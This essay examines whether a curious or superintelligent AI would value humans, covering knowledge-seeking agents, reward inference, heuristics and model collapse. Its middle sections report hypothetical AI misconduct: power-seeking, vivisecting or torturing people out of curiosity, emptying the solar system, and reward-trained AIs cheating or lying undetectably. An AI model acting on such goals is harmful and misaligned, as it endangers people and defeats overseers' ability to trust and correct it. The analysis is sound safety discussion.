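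Ring and Orseau thought that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently choose the box, since it could learn little from pictures it had programmed itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says this holds only if the agent can't predict the outside world and the box can't produce every possible picture at random with equal probability. A box that could do so would be a noisy TV, and it would keep the agent in that early analysis watching because that agent sought surprise. Rewarding information gain instead largely solves this, because the agent loses interest once it has learned how the box works. It also makes Yudkowsky's machine, which hides a pattern and then reveals it, less rewarding. An ideal agent can't learn more than 128 bits from a 128-bit seed, however many digits the machine prints, and it learns nothing if it treats the seed as random.

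Genewein and colleagues also expect such an agent to avoid irreversible changes, because these can destroy information it could otherwise learn later. For example, the eruption of Vesuvius turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in the library at Herculaneum to charcoal. People who tried to unroll them in the eighteenth century destroyed many, and researchers can now read parts of the unopened ones with X-ray scans. A patient knowledge-seeking agent would have left the scrolls unopened until it could scan them.

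The agent's patience depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it can learn 5 bits a year from a remote village by leaving it in peace, or 30 bits at once through a study that breaks the village up for good. An agent that counts only what it will learn in the next four years compares 20 bits with 30 and does the study. If it counts the next ten years, it compares 50 bits with 30 and leaves the village alone. The two theoretical works that compare Orseau's agents both give them a fixed horizon of this kind, so a designer would have to make that horizon long enough. Even a very patient agent would protect only what it had yet to learn, so it could burn a collection of scrolls once it had read them all.

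The last claim is that knowledge-seeking agents would tend to cooperate. Knowledge, unlike oil, isn't used up when one agent uses it, so two equally capable agents have a good reason to share discoveries that each can learn from. A superintelligent agent would get much less from people, who would know little that it didn't, apart from facts about themselves. Agents would also still compete for the matter and energy needed for the telescopes and particle accelerators that produce knowledge.

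*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects curiosity to power-seeking through empowerment, which is roughly a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes later. An agent that seeks empowerment will prefer regions where it can do more things, partly because it can learn more there. From the outside this looks like a desire for power, and the paper warns that the concern extends to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

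Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, objects more directly to curiosity as a sole goal. He considers it very improbable that a badly programmed AI would destroy humanity, but he calls the goal of extracting more information "rather ruthless". An AI whose only goal was to understand the world might torture people to measure how much pain they can tolerate. It might also become an "infovore" that devours whole star systems, digitising them and storing them in its archive. Replacing surprise with information gain would not prevent either outcome, since the agent would learn something new in both cases.

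Özkural suggests giving an AI several goals that balance one another, such as curiosity and preserving life. He thinks the best single rule on his list is to preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. The designer would still have to decide what counts as culture. All of human art could qualify if culture means any novel information that a society produces, but the AI would value far less of it if culture means only technology and science that improve predictions.

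### What would hold its attention

An AI that found people fascinating might still not be interested in what people value about themselves. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. A maximally curious AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

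Rough figures make the fingerprint example less silly than it sounds. If it takes 2,000 bits to record the ridges of one fingertip, the 80 billion or so fingers and thumbs of eight billion people hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, as much as the text of 40 million novels the length of *Persuasion*. An agent rewarded for surprise would value all this information. An agent rewarded for information gain might not, because it could learn how ridges form from far fewer fingers and treat the remaining fine detail, which is partly an accident of growth in the womb, as chance. But if it wants to know every fact about the world, it would value that detail too.

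Like Schmidhuber, Alexander expects an AI's curiosity about people to run out. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. After finding out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggled before drowning. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might likewise think intelligent lizard-people sounded more interesting.

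This argument gets stronger when information gain replaces surprise. The agent with the unknown coin could never gain more than the 1 bit it was missing. Likewise, an agent missing a trillion bits about how people think and live could expect to gain at most a trillion. If it studied efficiently, it would gain most of them early and then wait longer and longer for anything new. Nobody knows how large the total is. People keep inventing things, and eight billion of them reacting to one another could keep even a superintelligence busy for a while. But an agent that seeks information gain, which is the better design, would eventually tire of random behaviour, which a surprise-seeking agent might never do.

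An AI could also find something better to study before it had learned all it could from people. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity with rocks when he should compare it with everything else an AI could do with the same resources. If the problem with robots is that they are all identical, the AI can make different ones. Patel had raised much the same possibility on the podcast, describing a future in which a million varieties of robot occupy their own star systems and people are left on Earth.

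Musk's point about the small number of extra robots still has some force. An agent that wants information has good reason to study many different things, because it learns less from each additional example of the same kind. People also take up very little of the solar system. An agent that had already built a million varieties of robot might learn more by continuing to watch people than by using their resources to build one more variety. But it could easily learn more from the new robots, because it could design them to be as informative as possible, and people were not designed for that. The agent would also have to repeat the comparison as it learned more about people, and each time it would have less left to learn from them.

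People care which truths they learn, not just how much information they gain. Readers of *Persuasion* want to know whether Anne Elliot will marry Captain Wentworth, and hardly any of them want to know how often the letter e appears in the book. If interest were measured in bits, the letter count would be more interesting, because the exact number could easily provide 10 bits, while the answer to a yes-or-no question about the marriage can't provide more than 1.

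To build an AI that cared more about the marriage, designers would have to decide which truths matter and whose interests to follow, since genealogy fascinates some people and bores others. They would then have to express the answer as a goal they could train an AI to pursue, and check that the AI had actually adopted it. They would face the same difficulties in giving an AI human values, and curiosity was supposed to let Musk avoid choosing whose values to use. Adding beauty to the list raises similar difficulties, because somebody has to decide what is beautiful.

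Even an AI that shared readers' curiosity might find people most interesting when their lives were going badly. Austen keeps Anne and Wentworth apart for eight years before reuniting them, and few novelists would write about eight years of contentment. Alexander makes a similar point about scientists, whose interest in fruit flies is rarely good for the flies.

### Training an AI to be curious

Alexander also doubts that training could reliably make an AI curious in the intended way, because an AI could earn the same reward while pursuing any of many different goals. He imagines an AI that is rewarded whenever it does something that looks curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test of curiosity its developers devise.

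A curious AI's actual goal might be to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system, with extra weight for the atoms that people find interesting. While the AI is weak, it can pursue this goal only by exploring. Once it is powerful enough, it can instead destroy the solar system, because it can be certain of every fact about an empty one. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, because children would give it more to keep track of and it has no wish to learn about their lives.

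Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to Musk's claim that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. He argues that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

Orseau's ideal agent would not make this mistake. Each of its hypotheses describes how the world would respond to any sequence of actions, including leaving people alone. If the agent wiped people out, it would not learn what they would have done otherwise. The agent that empties the solar system has a subtly different goal, which is to have as few unanswered questions as possible about whatever exists now. But developers who only watched the two agents explore Guatemala could not tell them apart. A better definition of curiosity therefore resolves Alexander's example but not his broader argument, because developers would still need a way to train an AI to have that goal.

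On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised a similar worry with Musk, that an AI trained by rewards may learn to cheat in ways people can't detect. Musk wants tools that can trace a mistaken or deceptive thought in an AI to its origin. He also wants to test AIs against reality, because a rocket with a design error will blow up no matter what its designer believes. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people. Testing rockets also shows only whether an AI's beliefs about rockets are true, not whether it would rather learn about opera, fingerprints or the lottery.

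Alexander accepts that every AI developer has this problem, but thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. Companies can practise solving it on AIs that follow orders, because such AIs are already useful for office work, whereas a maximally curious AI might prefer studying insects to helping anyone. Some of the goals closest to the right kind of curiosity are also unusually nasty, since an AI with one of them might vivisect people. Alexander would prefer Musk to build an obedient AI and order it to be curious, because Musk could then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

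## What irrational behaviour could tell an intelligent agent

An agent that did not value knowledge for its own sake could still have practical reasons to study irrational behaviour. People's mistakes might help it work out what they want, suggest shortcuts for solving hard problems, or give it clues about how creatures on other planets think. Their erratic choices might even give it random numbers. But information has practical value only if it could change what an agent does, so each of these uses would matter only to an agent whose goals it served.

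### What mistakes reveal about wants

An agent that wanted to help people would have to find out what they want. *Reward inference* means working this out from their behaviour. The agent considers many possible sets of wants, calculates how a person with each set would probably behave, and gives more credence to the sets that fit the behaviour it sees.

A perfectly rational person's choices may not reveal how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Suppose they repeatedly choose between a novel worth 2 to them and a magazine worth 1. They pick the novel every time, but they would do the same if the novel were worth 5, so the agent learns only that they prefer the novel.

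Now suppose that the person sometimes picks the magazine by mistake, and does so less often when the novel is much better. In the standard model of this, Boltzmann rationality, people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the novel is worth N and the magazine M, then:

P(novel) = e^(βN) / (e^(βN) + e^(βM)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(N − M)))

The number β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β increases they get closer to perfect rationality. With β = 1, they pick the novel 73% of the time if they value the novel at 2 and the magazine at 1, and 98% of the time if they value the novel at 5 instead. In twenty choices they would pick the magazine about five times in the first case and probably never in the second, so the agent can estimate how much more they value the novel from how often they mistakenly pick the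 magazine.

The agent needs to know how large that gap is if it has to take risks on the person's behalf. Suppose it can get them the magazine for certain or take a one-in-three chance of getting the novel, and getting nothing is worth 0. If the novel is worth 2, the gamble is worth 0.67 and the agent should choose the magazine. If the novel is worth 5, the gamble is worth 1.67 and the agent should take the gamble.

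Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour can reveal far more about a person's wants than rational behaviour does. In some problems with only two options, a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible sets of wants they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify the right one. The researchers also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over random events. They could not use real people because nobody knows a real person's wants well enough to check the answer. In small, randomly generated problems, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses made wants easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided it had the right strength.

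In one of their simulations, a driver could care about speed at any of four levels, so the agent had 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars at every level, which revealed almost nothing. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they cared less, which revealed about 1 bit.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but a rational person who wanted to be understood could do that too. A rational person can also reveal the size of a gap in value between two outcomes if the agent asks the right question. Suppose the agent offers them a choice between something worth 2 to them for certain and a gamble that gives them something worth 5 with probability q and something worth 1 otherwise. They switch to the gamble when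 q passes 1/4, so the agent learns that the step from 1 to 2 is a quarter of the step from 1 to 5. Mistakes are therefore most useful to an agent that can't choose its questions, such as one studying records of people who have died.

Even an agent that can ask questions may benefit from consulting imperfect people. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated an agent that learned about restaurants by asking 21 teachers which of two they preferred. The agent knew how consistent each teacher was. It learned fastest by starting with the more rational teachers, who showed it which features were good or bad, and later turning to less rational ones, whose mistakes showed how much each feature mattered. A teacher who answered purely at random (β = 0) would have taught it nothing, because the answers wouldn't depend on what the teacher wanted.

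These results assume that the agent knows what kind of irrationality people have. When Chan and colleagues' agent treated systematically biased people as if their mistakes were random, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a bigger one further away. An agent that expects only random slips will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the bigger one. Chan and colleagues' agent often did much better when it identified the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

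Developers who train language models on people's judgements tend to treat bias as contamination. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers had a language model estimate the probability D that a bias had affected each judgement, and then set

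β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. A suspicious judgement gets a β near 0 and hardly affects training. With this adjustment, models learned to prefer unbiased answers more often, even when three-quarters of the training judgements favoured the biased one. The method works without a detailed theory of each bias, but it discards the evidence that Chan and colleagues hope to use.

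### Telling wants from mistakes

To learn from a bias, an agent has to recognise it as a bias, and behaviour alone can't tell it which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. Together they produce a policy π, a complete account of what the person does in every situation:

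p(R) = π

The agent sees a person's behaviour, π, and wants to know their reward function, R. But for any R, some planner would turn it into π. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the agent knows π perfectly.

Very different explanations can predict the same behaviour if we adjust our assumptions about how the person plans. When a student keeps handing in essays late, most people would say that the student wants to be on time and underestimates the work. But the student might want to be late and plan it perfectly, or want nothing and submit late out of fixed habit. The student might even hate being on time, yet be late only because of hopeless planning.

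Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The theory that a person wants to do exactly what they do needs little more than a description of their behaviour. A more sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation would have to include how much stronger. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner that turns wants into actions gives another theory of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything.

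Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and nobody has defined exactly what makes an explanation sensible. But even without that definition, an agent has to start with some assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

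Inference remains difficult even if an agent assumes that people plan well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can always fit someone's behaviour perfectly by treating each action as more rewarding the more often the person takes it. Such an agent might decide that a commuter loves walking to the station, and expect the walks to continue after the railway closes. It can rule out many such errors by watching people in two sufficiently different environments, or people who plan different distances ahead. These remedies work when the agent already knows roughly how people turn wants into actions, but they don't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no realistic model of how people turn wants into actions will ever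 be completely accurate, so they study how wrong a model can be before the agent's conclusions become badly wrong.

An agent can also mistake a biased person for an unbiased one in a different situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the results. Suppose the machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time, but the person overlooks half of their wins. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose machines pay out 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only which machines the two people choose can never tell them apart.

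Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering. If the observer makes the person's favourite machine fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give up on it, while someone who explains away bad news will keep playing. The test would not expose the person who overlooks half of their wins, because that person sees losses correctly. A superintelligent agent could presumably check how often the machines really pay, which would solve the slot-machine puzzle without any interference. If it did have to interfere, it would need a living person or a very good simulation, and records of the dead would not be enough.

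Literature could help an agent learn the assumptions people use to separate wants from mistakes. In *Persuasion*, Anne Elliot loves Captain Wentworth but breaks off their engagement at nineteen on the advice of an older friend. Someone who saw only her behaviour might conclude that she didn't want to marry him, but Austen tells the reader what she felt and why she gave him up. Anne eventually decides that the advice was bad but that she was right to follow it. The novel gives an agent an example of how people argue about mistakes, though not a definitive list of Anne's, because readers can disagree with her.

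But people's accounts of one another are not always accurate. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several language models, including GPT-4o, with a large collection of real human decisions, and found that the models expected people to be more rational than they were. People make the same mistake about each other, so the models may have learned it from human writing. Today's models are much more capable and may predict people better, but an agent would still be wise to check what people write against what they do.

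This effort makes sense for an agent that wants to give people what they want. An agent that only wanted to predict people, or to sell them things, could do very well with the policy π and would seldom need to know which of their actions were mistakes. Even π would be useless to an agent that didn't need to deal with people. Reward inference therefore can't give an indifferent agent a reason to start caring about people.

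### Shortcuts that work

Useful shortcuts would interest a much wider range of agents, since almost any ambitious goal involves hard problems. Many apparent failures of human reasoning come from *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. For example, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) explain in *Homo Heuristicus* that a player can reach the place where a ball comes down by attending to a single variable, the angle of gaze, and keeping it constant while running, without calculating the ball's path.

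*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), an earlier article with the same main title, argues that using less information, computation and time can make a judgement more accurate. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the single most informative cue that distinguishes them and ignores everything else. To guess which of two cities is larger, someone might ask only whether either has a team in the top football league. Another rule, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and treats them all as equally important. Supporters of these rules, quoted by Collins in *The power of heuristics*, explain that a complicated method can mistake coincidences in a small set of examples for real patterns. A simple rule is less likely to do this because it has fewer adjustable parts.

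A small calculation illustrates when ignoring information helps. Suppose an agent could use an extra cue to improve its predictions, but has to estimate the cue's effect from n examples. If the true effect is b and the random variation in each example has variance σ², ignoring the cue adds b² to the average squared error, while using it adds about σ²/n. With b = 1 and σ² = 25, the comparison looks like this:

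| Examples | Error added by ignoring the cue | Error added by using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |

With ten examples, the agent should ignore the cue however fast its computer is, because computing power can't make up for missing data. So even a superintelligent agent could find simple rules useful when it had little experience, such as in its first dealings with an unfamiliar species.

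A superintelligent agent wouldn't have to copy simple rules such as take-the-best and tallying from people. These two rules are mathematically equivalent to a full statistical analysis that starts with infinitely strong beliefs about how the cues should be weighted. An agent with enough computing power could start with weaker beliefs and let the data adjust them, which usually gives better results than either the strict rule or an analysis with no starting beliefs. Supporters of heuristics also accept that only some simple rules work well in any given environment, so the agent would have to check whether a rule that fits human environments also fits its own.

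The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths study heuristics as a sensible use of limited computation, an approach called resource rationality. With colleagues, they have used it to explain anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. Suppose someone guessing the price of a bottle of wine starts £64 too high. Each moment of thought halves the remaining error, but is worth the effort only if it removes more than £3 of it. The first four moments remove £32, £16, £8 and £4, but a fifth would remove only £2, so the person should stop thinking while the guess is still £4 too high.

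Someone who did this every time would always err towards the starting number, but could not do better without wasting effort. If each moment of thinking used up only 0.01 of an agent's points, the agent should continue for twelve moments and would end up less than two pence out. Under the same principle, the person and the agent should stop at different points, so the agent would gain nothing by imitating the person's £4 error. It could still infer from the error how much effort thinking takes the person, which might be useful if it was trying to help.

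Armstrong and Mindermann discuss whether this approach could also separate what people want from their mistakes. A researcher could try to explain a bias as the best use of limited computation in the environment where people's ancestors lived, and infer from that how people plan. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they clearly don't.

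Current AI models suggest which human quirks might survive as machines become more capable. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to document human biases. In tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is, large, advanced models often gave rational answers. In tasks about preferences, models became more like people as they grew larger or more advanced. So better models seem to make fewer mistakes of judgement, but they don't necessarily lose human-like preferences, perhaps because they learned those from human writing. Asking the models to be rational also reduced their biases.

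Heylighen defends human irrationality more boldly. He argues that people have many partly independent values, which evolution added one by one, and that the conflicts between them are "not a bug, but a feature". For example, a hungry person eats freely and later remembers wanting to lose weight, and an animal walks towards food until it hears a twig crack and fear takes over. Because these values restrain one another, a creature with many of them is less likely to go to extremes and more likely to cope with the unexpected. He thinks no amount of computing power would remove the need for such guidance.

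His examples don't require inconsistent values. A single utility function can rank food highly when a creature is starving and lower when it is not, and can rank escape above eating when there is a sign of danger. A person whose preferences were circular could pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea, and end up with the original tea and less money, which wouldn't make them more robust.

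Heylighen's argument works better for an agent that isn't sure its goals are stated correctly. Such an agent might learn a lot from how people balance competing values. For example, if its designers told it to maximise the number of happy faces it sees, a second value like respect for what people ask for could stop it from covering the planet in pictures of smiles. An agent certain that it wanted only to see happy faces would treat that second value as an obstacle.

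Once an agent has learned a shortcut from people, it can record the shortcut and no longer needs them for it. The rule for catching a ball, for example, fits in one sentence. People would be a continuing source of shortcuts only if they kept discovering ones that the agent could use and couldn't find more quickly by itself.

### People as a sample of evolved minds

An agent that expected to meet other civilisations might study people to learn how evolved minds usually choose. It could use this knowledge to predict whether strangers would keep a bargain or how they would respond to a threat. An agent that never met anyone might still want the knowledge if it followed the kind of decision theory Chakrabarti describes, in which its choices matter to agents it can't affect.

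People are the only technological species anyone has observed, and one example can teach an agent more than the tenth or the hundredth. Suppose the agent wonders what share of civilisations have some trait, such as valuing an immediate reward far above a slightly later one. If it begins by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then finds the trait in k out of n independent civilisations, the probability that the next one has it is

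(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If an agent uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability that another civilisation has a particular trait, its estimate is 1/2 before it studies anyone. The estimate rises to 2/3 after the agent finds the trait in people, and would rise to 3/4 if it found the trait in a second civilisation. Observing eight billion people can't bring the agent close to certainty, because they inherited most of how their minds work from the same ancestors and so count as roughly one example.

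The agent could learn more about which traits are likely to evolve elsewhere by studying other animals. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that bats, birds and dragonflies keep a constant angle to their prey, as dogs do to a Frisbee. The ancestors of dragonflies and dogs separated more than 500 million years ago, so this solution probably evolved more than once. A rule that works for any animal chasing a moving object might well exist on other planets too. Most human peculiarities lack such evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so even some basic habits of thought vary within our species.

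The agent could make some predictions from evolutionary theory without studying people in detail. Heylighen describes tastes and feelings as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. These signals are sometimes wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Creatures that evolved elsewhere would presumably have imperfect signals too, so the agent could expect them to have irrational cravings, but it couldn't work out from the human love of sugar what they would crave.

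The agent might try to fill the gaps by simulating evolution many times. Heylighen thinks simulations could teach researchers a lot about how goals arise, but notes that even the simplest bacterium depends on physical and chemical detail that nobody could fully reproduce. Life on Earth has evolved with all of that detail for billions of years, so an agent that cares about aliens has a reason to study it carefully before disturbing it. That reason applies to octopuses and dragonflies at least as much as to people.

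However, any civilisation able to reach the agent might also have built superintelligent machines. In that case, the agent could learn more about those machines from its own history than from how people choose between a reward today and one tomorrow. Human minds would still be relevant if the machines had inherited goals from their makers, though the agent would have to guess both what the makers wanted and how well they had passed it on.

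### Unpredictability as a supply of random numbers

Some agents would find unpredictability itself useful. An agent playing a game like rock paper scissors against an equally capable opponent needs to choose at random, because the opponent could exploit any pattern. Agents also need random numbers to make secret keys and to run many kinds of simulation. But people are a poor source of randomness. When they make up a series of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs look wrong to them. If someone switches 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this can guess the next toss correctly 60% of the time.

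A physical device has no such habit. It can measure electrical noise, radioactive decay, or whether a single particle of light passes through a half-silvered mirror. It also uses far less energy per bit. A person uses about 100 watts, so even one who produced 10 perfectly random bits a second would use 10 joules per bit. A 1-watt device producing ten million bits a second would use a ten-millionth of a joule per bit, a hundred million times less. Letting a person decide would give the agent no extra protection from a rival that could predict its every thought, because the rival couldn't predict radioactive decay either.

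People who admire a novelist or musician for being unpredictable don't usually mean that the work is random. A page of random letters is harder to predict than any page of *Ulysses*, but hardly anyone would want to read it.

### Looking down on irrational people, or loving them for it

An agent that learned about human irrationality might also think less of people for it. *AGI will know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an artificial general intelligence, an AI that at least matches human abilities in every area, would soon discover that people can't be reasoned with and would have to conclude that humans are inferior. The post says that people care about a street because they met their spouse there, not because it has 25 lanterns, and that they often make a decision first and justify it afterwards. If people asked the AI to settle a conflict such as the one over Kashmir, and then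 argued endlessly about honour while others suffered, the AI might decide that they did not really want a solution.

One commenter replied that the post mistakes complicated wants for failures of reasoning. A person who loves a street because of a memory has made no mistake about the street, and counting its lanterns would not help anyone understand that person. One of the post's examples also relies on the gambler's fallacy. It suggests that people should be more willing to fly after a plane crash because crashes almost never happen in quick succession, but one crash doesn't by itself make the next less likely.

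In another reply, a commenter asked what the word "inferior" would add to an AI's other beliefs. The AI could work out whether people keep their promises, or whether it could use their atoms for something else, and these facts might affect what it did. Once it knew them, judging people inferior overall would tell it nothing more. The same commenter observed that a calculator will add up the figures even for a foolish scheme, so a perfectly rational agent could serve irrational people without contradiction.

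The post's author expected people to exasperate the AI by rejecting its plans for trivial reasons. Another commenter asked why it would feel frustration at all, since people have that emotion for evolutionary reasons. The author answered that any self-aware agent would probably compare itself with others and develop feelings about the comparison. This is possible, but an agent can make a comparison without having any feelings about it. A person who is worse at something can also still matter to those who are better at it, as children do to their parents.

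People's irrationality could still matter to an AI that had other reasons to be hostile or unhelpful. If it wanted their land, their poor planning would make the land easier to take. If it was considering a bargain, it might reasonably refuse to deal with partners who often broke their word. In both cases the AI would be acting on its own goals and on facts about people, and would not need to feel contempt for them.

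One commenter said that all life should be irrational, that even the will to live is irrational, and that an AI would need "positive delusions" to have any will of its own. But an agent can want to live without having any delusions.

An agent could value irrationality for its own sake, but it would behave very differently from an agent that valued the information irrationality provides. Imagine a pill that stops people from underestimating how long their work will take. An agent that had studied this bias in order to help people would be glad if they took it. An agent interested in shortcuts or alien minds might want to finish its observations first, but would then have no objection. An agent that loved the bias for its own sake would want people to keep missing their deadlines even after it had learned all it could from the bias.

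An agent could value people's freedom to enjoy love affairs, rituals and crosswords as an end in itself and still hand out the pill.

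## Human writing and art as training data

Developers already train AI models on human writing and art, which might give a superintelligent agent a practical reason to protect writers and artists, whether or not it liked their work. If AIs that learn from other AIs get steadily worse, they will always need new human work. This argument assumes that machine-made text is a poor substitute for human text in training, and that machines have no other way to learn what they need.

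### How models forget rare things

The first assumption draws on research into *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought the problem to wide attention.

The simplest cause is bad luck in sampling. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match the results, so that it can never land on 2. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time, so the first copy of the die will usually be missing a face. Later copies can't get it back, because each one depends only on rolls of the one before.

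Suppose that one text in a thousand is a sonnet, and that each new model learns from a thousand texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no sonnets, in which case no later model will write one. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with no other source of text, the models will eventually write only one kind. The chance that any given kind is the one that remains equals its original share, so sonnets have a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only thing the final model can write.

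Sampling alone reduces variety slowly. In this example, it would take about 690 generations to halve the chance that two randomly chosen texts are of different kinds, and it would take longer with real training sets, which contain far more than a thousand texts. But models also copy imperfectly, because a model may be too simple to represent everything in its training data, or training may fail to find the best fit.

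*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that people can speed up the loss by running models at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. Suppose a model calls the sea "blue" nine times out of ten and "wine-dark" the tenth time. A temperature of 0.5 squares those 9-to-1 odds to 81-to-1, so "wine-dark" appears only 1.2% of the time. If a second model learns from this output and runs at the same temperature, it will write "wine-dark" about 0.015% of the time.

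Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. Then they gave the models a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model produced muddled remarks about church architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with a few things it would never have produced. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

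### Keeping the originals

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old training data. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next model. The models' errors grew with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

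They also worked out the error for a much simpler statistical model. Count the error from the first round of training as 1. If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n. If the data accumulate, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, so its mistakes have 1/i as much influence. The error is a squared quantity, so that generation adds at most 1/i², and the total can never exceed

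1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

More data alone does not stop error from growing. If each model generates a dataset as large as the accumulated data would have been, but the original data is gone, generation i adds about 1/i to the error, and the total grows slowly without limit.

| Generations | Error if new data replace old | Error if ever larger new datasets replace old | Maximum error if all data are kept |
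| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories in the experiment. A fixed set of these stories protected the later models, even though no person had written them.

The protection was weaker for one kind of image model, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. Keeping the old pictures slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer had glasses or other accessories.

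Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows without limit. In one case, two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse.

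Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers throw away all their old data after each round, which is unrealistic. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, a standard measure of error settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss matters a good deal for literature, because a model could lose everything it knew about writing like James Joyce with hardly any effect on its average error.

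More recent theory also suggests that models can avoid collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, they can do so even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, though it constructs artificial cases where collapse comes arbitrarily fast. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learned from stable sources.

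Some synthetic text helps in training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on two-thirds ordinary web text and one-third AI-rephrased web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. AI-written textbooks were much less useful, and models trained only on them did notably worse. Rephrasing may have worked better because a rephrased web page still contains what its original author had to say.

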